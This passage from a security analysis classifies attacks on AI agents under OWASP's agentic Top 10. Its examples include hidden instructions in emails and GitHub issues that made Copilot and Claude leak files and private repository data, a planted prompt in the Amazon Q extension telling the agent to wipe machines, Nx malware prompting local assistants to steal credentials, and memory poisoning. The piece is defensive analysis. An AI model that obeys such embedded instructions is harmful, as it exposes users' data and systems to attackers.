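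ASI01 (Agent Goal Hijack) covers instructions hidden in material that an agent reads while working. Sotiropoulos gives the example of an email containing a hidden request for the full conversation and earlier attachments. When a user later asks Microsoft's Copilot to summarise the thread, it sends the files out. If the same text were in a tool descriptor, OWASP would call it tool-descriptor injection and put it under ASI04.

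A model might react identically in both cases, but the company chose the tool and can pin its descriptor or drop its supplier, while it can't pin incoming email.

ASI05 (Unexpected Code Execution) covers agents that generate or run unsafe code. In Sotiropoulos's example, Auto-GPT, an early autonomous agent, visits an attacker's web page and follows an instruction to download and run a script, which gives the attacker control of the host computer. The script is arguably a malicious third-party component, so ASI04 would apply too. The overlap is clearer with a malicious package. *Package Security Problems for AI Agents* (2026) points out that one can run code during installation, with whatever permissions the agent has. Such an attack falls under ASI04 for how the code arrived and under ASI05 for what it did.

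One draft of ASI04 also included a bug in AutoGPT that let attackers insert code through a task description. Nobody supplied a bad component in that attack, so ASI05 alone fits better.

ASI06 (Memory and Context Poisoning) covers false or malicious material in what an agent remembers or retrieves. Indusface's *OWASP Top 10 Agentic AI* distinguishes it from goal hijack by its persistence, since corrupted memory affects later sessions. The *ASI04* draft sets the boundary between ASI04 and ASI06 at the point where the agent takes in content. It treats checks that reject malicious retrieved content as supply chain controls, even though they also protect the agent's memory. Taken literally, this would make every document an agent retrieves part of its supply chain, and much of ASI06 would fall under ASI04.

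It makes more sense to apply ASI04 only when an outside party supplies the memory store, index or dataset. *SoK* (Yang, Yang and colleagues, 2026), a survey of attacks on agents at runtime, describes MINJA, which plants false records in an agent's memory through ordinary queries. The attack succeeds 76.8% of the time on average and requires no access to the memory store. No supplier is involved, so only ASI06 applies. Both ASI04 and ASI06 apply when a genuine search plugin relies on another company's index and an attacker has gradually filled that index with misleading entries.

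ASI07 (Insecure Inter-Agent Communication) covers messages that an attacker forges, alters or replays. If someone changes the amount in an order passing between two genuine agents, only ASI07 applies, because neither agent is compromised. A fake agent can fall under both entries. Sotiropoulos's example of ASI07 is an attacker who registers a fake agent with a copied descriptor, so that other agents send it privileged instructions. The draft's rule puts this under ASI04, because the fake agent is an impersonated component. *Package Security Problems for AI Agents* compares registering such an agent to squatting on a package name in a public registry. Both labels are useful, because the registry should have rejected the fake agent and the other agents should have checked its identity.

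Much of this overlap arises because the list mixes causes with effects. ASI04 describes how an attacker gets in, while ASI05, ASI08 (Cascading Failures) and ASI10 (Rogue Agents) mostly describe what happens afterwards. A bad package that ran code on one agent, spread errors to others and left an attacker in control of all of them would fit all four entries. *Package Security Problems for AI Agents* found scenarios involving packages in all ten entries. Incident counts by entry therefore depend heavily on whether people classify incidents by cause or effect.

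### Three questions for classifying an attack

The draft's rule and the borders above suggest three questions:

1. Had someone tampered with, faked or hijacked a component that the agent relied on? If so, ASI04 applies, whatever happened next.
2. Did the attacker's instruction arrive in a component or in ordinary content, such as an email or a web page? Ordinary content points to ASI01, or to ASI06 if the instruction stays in the agent's memory.
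3. What harm followed? The answer may add a second entry, such as ASI02 for the misuse of a genuine tool or ASI05 for code execution.

Postmark-mcp contained no instruction to a model, so the second question doesn't apply and ASI04 covers it. In other cases, component and content are harder to tell apart. A package's README, which explains how to use it, comes with the component, but an agent may read it through the same search system it uses for any other document. If the publisher hid an instruction there, ASI04 is the better label, because the remedy is to reject the package.

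When an attack fits two entries, someone has to decide which to record first. A commenter on M and Goodman's draft suggested that when one agent fakes its identity and then persuades another to misuse a tool, identity is the primary cause if the fake identity made the misuse possible. By the same reasoning, ASI04 comes first when the rest of the attack depended on a compromised component.

### Amazon Q, GitHub MCP and Nx

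In July 2025 an attacker got malicious code into the VS Code editor extension for Amazon Q, a coding assistant. According to AWS (2025), Amazon's cloud division, an access token had permissions that were too broad. The attacker used it to add code to the extension's public repository, and Amazon's release process automatically included that code in the next version. JFrog's *Amazon Q VS Code Extension Compromised with Malicious Code* (2025) explains that the code ran Amazon's genuine Q command-line tool with a prompt telling the agent to wipe the user's machine and delete cloud resources.

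The *ASI04* draft says thousands of developers were affected, whereas JFrog reports Amazon's statement that no users were. Both can be true if the draft is counting developers who received the bad version, because the prompt did not work as intended. 404 Media's *Hacker Plants Computer 'Wiping' Commands in Amazon's AI Coding Agent* also rated the risk of wiped computers as low.

OWASP's draft listed the Amazon Q case under ASI04, but when OWASP launched the published list, it gave the case as an example of ASI02 (tool misuse). ASI04 applies because the attacker tampered with the extension, and ASI02 also applies because the intended harm would have come through genuine tools. ASI04 should come first because the planted code made the misuse possible. A team that saw only tool misuse might restrict what the command-line tool can delete, which would limit the damage but leave the token and the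 release process open to the next attacker. LLM03:2025 would also cover the case, since the extension is a software package with malicious code in it.

The GitHub MCP exploit, OWASP's launch example for ASI04, fits that entry much less well. The researchers who found it describe something different from the *ASI04* draft, which describes a malicious public tool with hidden instructions in its metadata. Sotiropoulos also blames malicious metadata or parameters, and *Package Security Problems for AI Agents*, which takes its scenarios from the published list, has a similar case of a malicious tool package.

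In Invariant Labs' *GitHub MCP Exploited* (2025), Marco Milanta and Luca Beurer-Kellner set up a GitHub account with one public repository and several private ones. They posted an issue (a bug report or request) with hidden instructions in the public repository. The account's owner then asked Claude 4 Opus, connected to GitHub's official MCP server, to look at the open issues. The agent read the planted issue and copied information from the private repositories into a proposed code change that anyone could see. The leak included the name of a private project, the owner's plan to move to South America, and a salary.

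Invariant Labs states that the attack works with fully trusted tools and that the server's code has no flaw. DevClass' *Researchers warn of prompt injection vulnerability in GitHub MCP*, which one version of OWASP's draft cites as its source, also reports that the instruction was in a GitHub issue. Because the instruction arrived in ordinary content and no one had compromised a component, the exploit is a goal hijack (ASI01) that led to tool misuse (ASI02).

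A team that mislabels this attack would choose the wrong safeguards. Pinning the tool descriptor, checking the server's signature and allowing only GitHub's official server would not have stopped it. Invariant Labs instead recommends tokens with access to fewer repositories, along with a rule that blocks an agent from using more than one repository in a session. The agent could then read the malicious issue but could not reach the private data. The rule would hinder developers whose work spans several repositories. DevClass reports another proposal, to show the agent only contributions from people with permission to change the repository. This would also hide many useful bug reports from outsiders.

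The *ASI04* draft describes how attackers exploited a vulnerable automated workflow on GitHub to publish a backdoored version of Nx, a build tool for JavaScript projects, on npm. After installation, a script searched the developer's machine for AI assistants such as Claude, Gemini, Codex and Amazon Q. It prompted them to find the most valuable passwords and keys, and sent what they found to repositories that the attackers controlled. The attackers then used stolen GitHub tokens to make thousands of private repositories public, across hundreds of organisations.

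ASI04 comes first here as well, though Nx was not part of the assistants' supply chain and would not have appeared in a complete inventory of an assistant's own models, prompts and tools. The malware used genuine assistants that happened to be on the same machine as search tools. ASI02 fits that part of the attack only loosely, because the misuse began with malware rather than with an agent's own choice. The link to agents is stronger in *Package Security Problems for AI Agents*, which describes coding agents that automatically installed a poisoned Nx release without human review.

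| Case | Compromised component | Where the instruction arrived | Harm | Best fit |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Amazon Q | Editor extension | In the extension's code | Attempted deletion through genuine tools | ASI04, then ASI02 |
| GitHub MCP | None | In a public issue | Private data published through genuine tools | ASI01, then ASI02 |
| Nx | npm package | In the package's script | Stolen credentials, exposed repositories | ASI04, and loosely ASI02 |

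### How often the categories overlap

Shifat, Baburaj and colleagues (2026) measured this kind of overlap in *LLM-Enabled Open-Source Systems in the Wild*, although they used the 2025 LLM list rather than the agentic one. They searched GitHub's database of security advisories for terms such as "llm", "langchain" and "mcp", and found 295 advisories published between January 2025 and January 2026, affecting 133 packages. They set aside 35 for packages unrelated to language models and drew a random sample of 100 from the remaining 260.

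Two of the researchers labelled each advisory independently and could give it more than one category. Before they discussed and settled their differences, their Cohen's kappa was 0.76, where 0 means agreement no better than chance and 1 means perfect agreement.

Supply Chain (LLM03:2025) was the most common category, with 44 of the 100 advisories. Excessive Agency had 20 and Prompt Injection 18. Thirty-seven advisories had more than one label, and the most frequent pair was Supply Chain with Excessive Agency, at 12. Shifat and colleagues take this pair as a sign that weaknesses in connected components become more serious when a system can also take actions.

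The overlap between Supply Chain and Excessive Agency is less striking given how common Supply Chain is. If the two labels were unrelated, about nine of the 20 Excessive Agency advisories would also carry the Supply Chain label by chance, only slightly fewer than the actual 12. Prompt Injection and Excessive Agency appeared together 10 times, when chance would produce fewer than four. The numbers are small, but they suggest that manipulated instructions and harmful actions are harder to separate from each other than either is from supply chain problems. The GitHub MCP exploit also combines Prompt Injection and Excessive Agency.

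The figure of 44 is a poor measure of how common supply chain attacks are. Every advisory in the sample concerns a package that other software may depend on, so an annotator could defend the Supply Chain label for almost any of them. Most of the underlying faults were also familiar programming errors. The most frequent flaw among the Supply Chain advisories lets an attacker run operating system commands, and the next most frequent is missing authentication. LLM03:2025 covers such flaws, but a package with an accidental flaw might not meet ASI04's published definition until someone exploits it.

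### A wider definition of the supply chain

Unlike OWASP, Yang and colleagues count anything an agent takes in while it runs as a dependency, including web pages and its own memories. In their example, an AI agent that books trips searches for hotels in Berlin and finds a blog that promises a corporate discount. It then downloads a Python library that the blog recommends. OWASP's list would put the misleading blog under ASI01 and the malicious library under ASI04. Yang and colleagues treat the blog as a supplier too, because its text determined what the agent did next.

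Yang and colleagues distinguish a data supply chain from a tool supply chain. The data supply chain includes injected instructions that last for one session, which OWASP files under ASI01, and poisoned memories that persist, which it files under ASI06. The tool supply chain covers discovery (the agent chooses a tool), implementation (the tool's code is loaded) and invocation (the agent calls the tool). Yang and colleagues write the call as Invoke(T, θ, C) → (o, Δ), where T is the tool, θ its arguments, C a context that includes the agent's credentials, o the output and Δ the side effects. An attacker can leave T untouched and change only θ, such as the account number in a payment. OWASP would call this tool misuse, while they count it as an attack on the tool supply chain.

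The wider definition makes it easier to trace an attack that spreads. For example, an agent might read a malicious instruction and copy it into a company wiki, where a second agent later finds it. Yang and colleagues call this a viral agent loop. The first agent has become a supplier to the second, although nobody registered or installed anything. Under OWASP's list, a team would have to describe the same event as a combination of goal hijack, memory poisoning and cascading failures.

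But such a broad definition is less helpful for choosing safeguards. A company can allowlist its twelve approved tools, but not every web page its agent might read. Yang and colleagues match different defences to different stages: separating instructions from data for incoming content, allowlists for discovery, signed inventories for implementation, and limited permissions for invocation. They also warn that a manipulated agent can do harm with a genuine, verified tool. OWASP's narrower definition keeps that case out of ASI04, where a team might otherwise try to solve it by checking more signatures.
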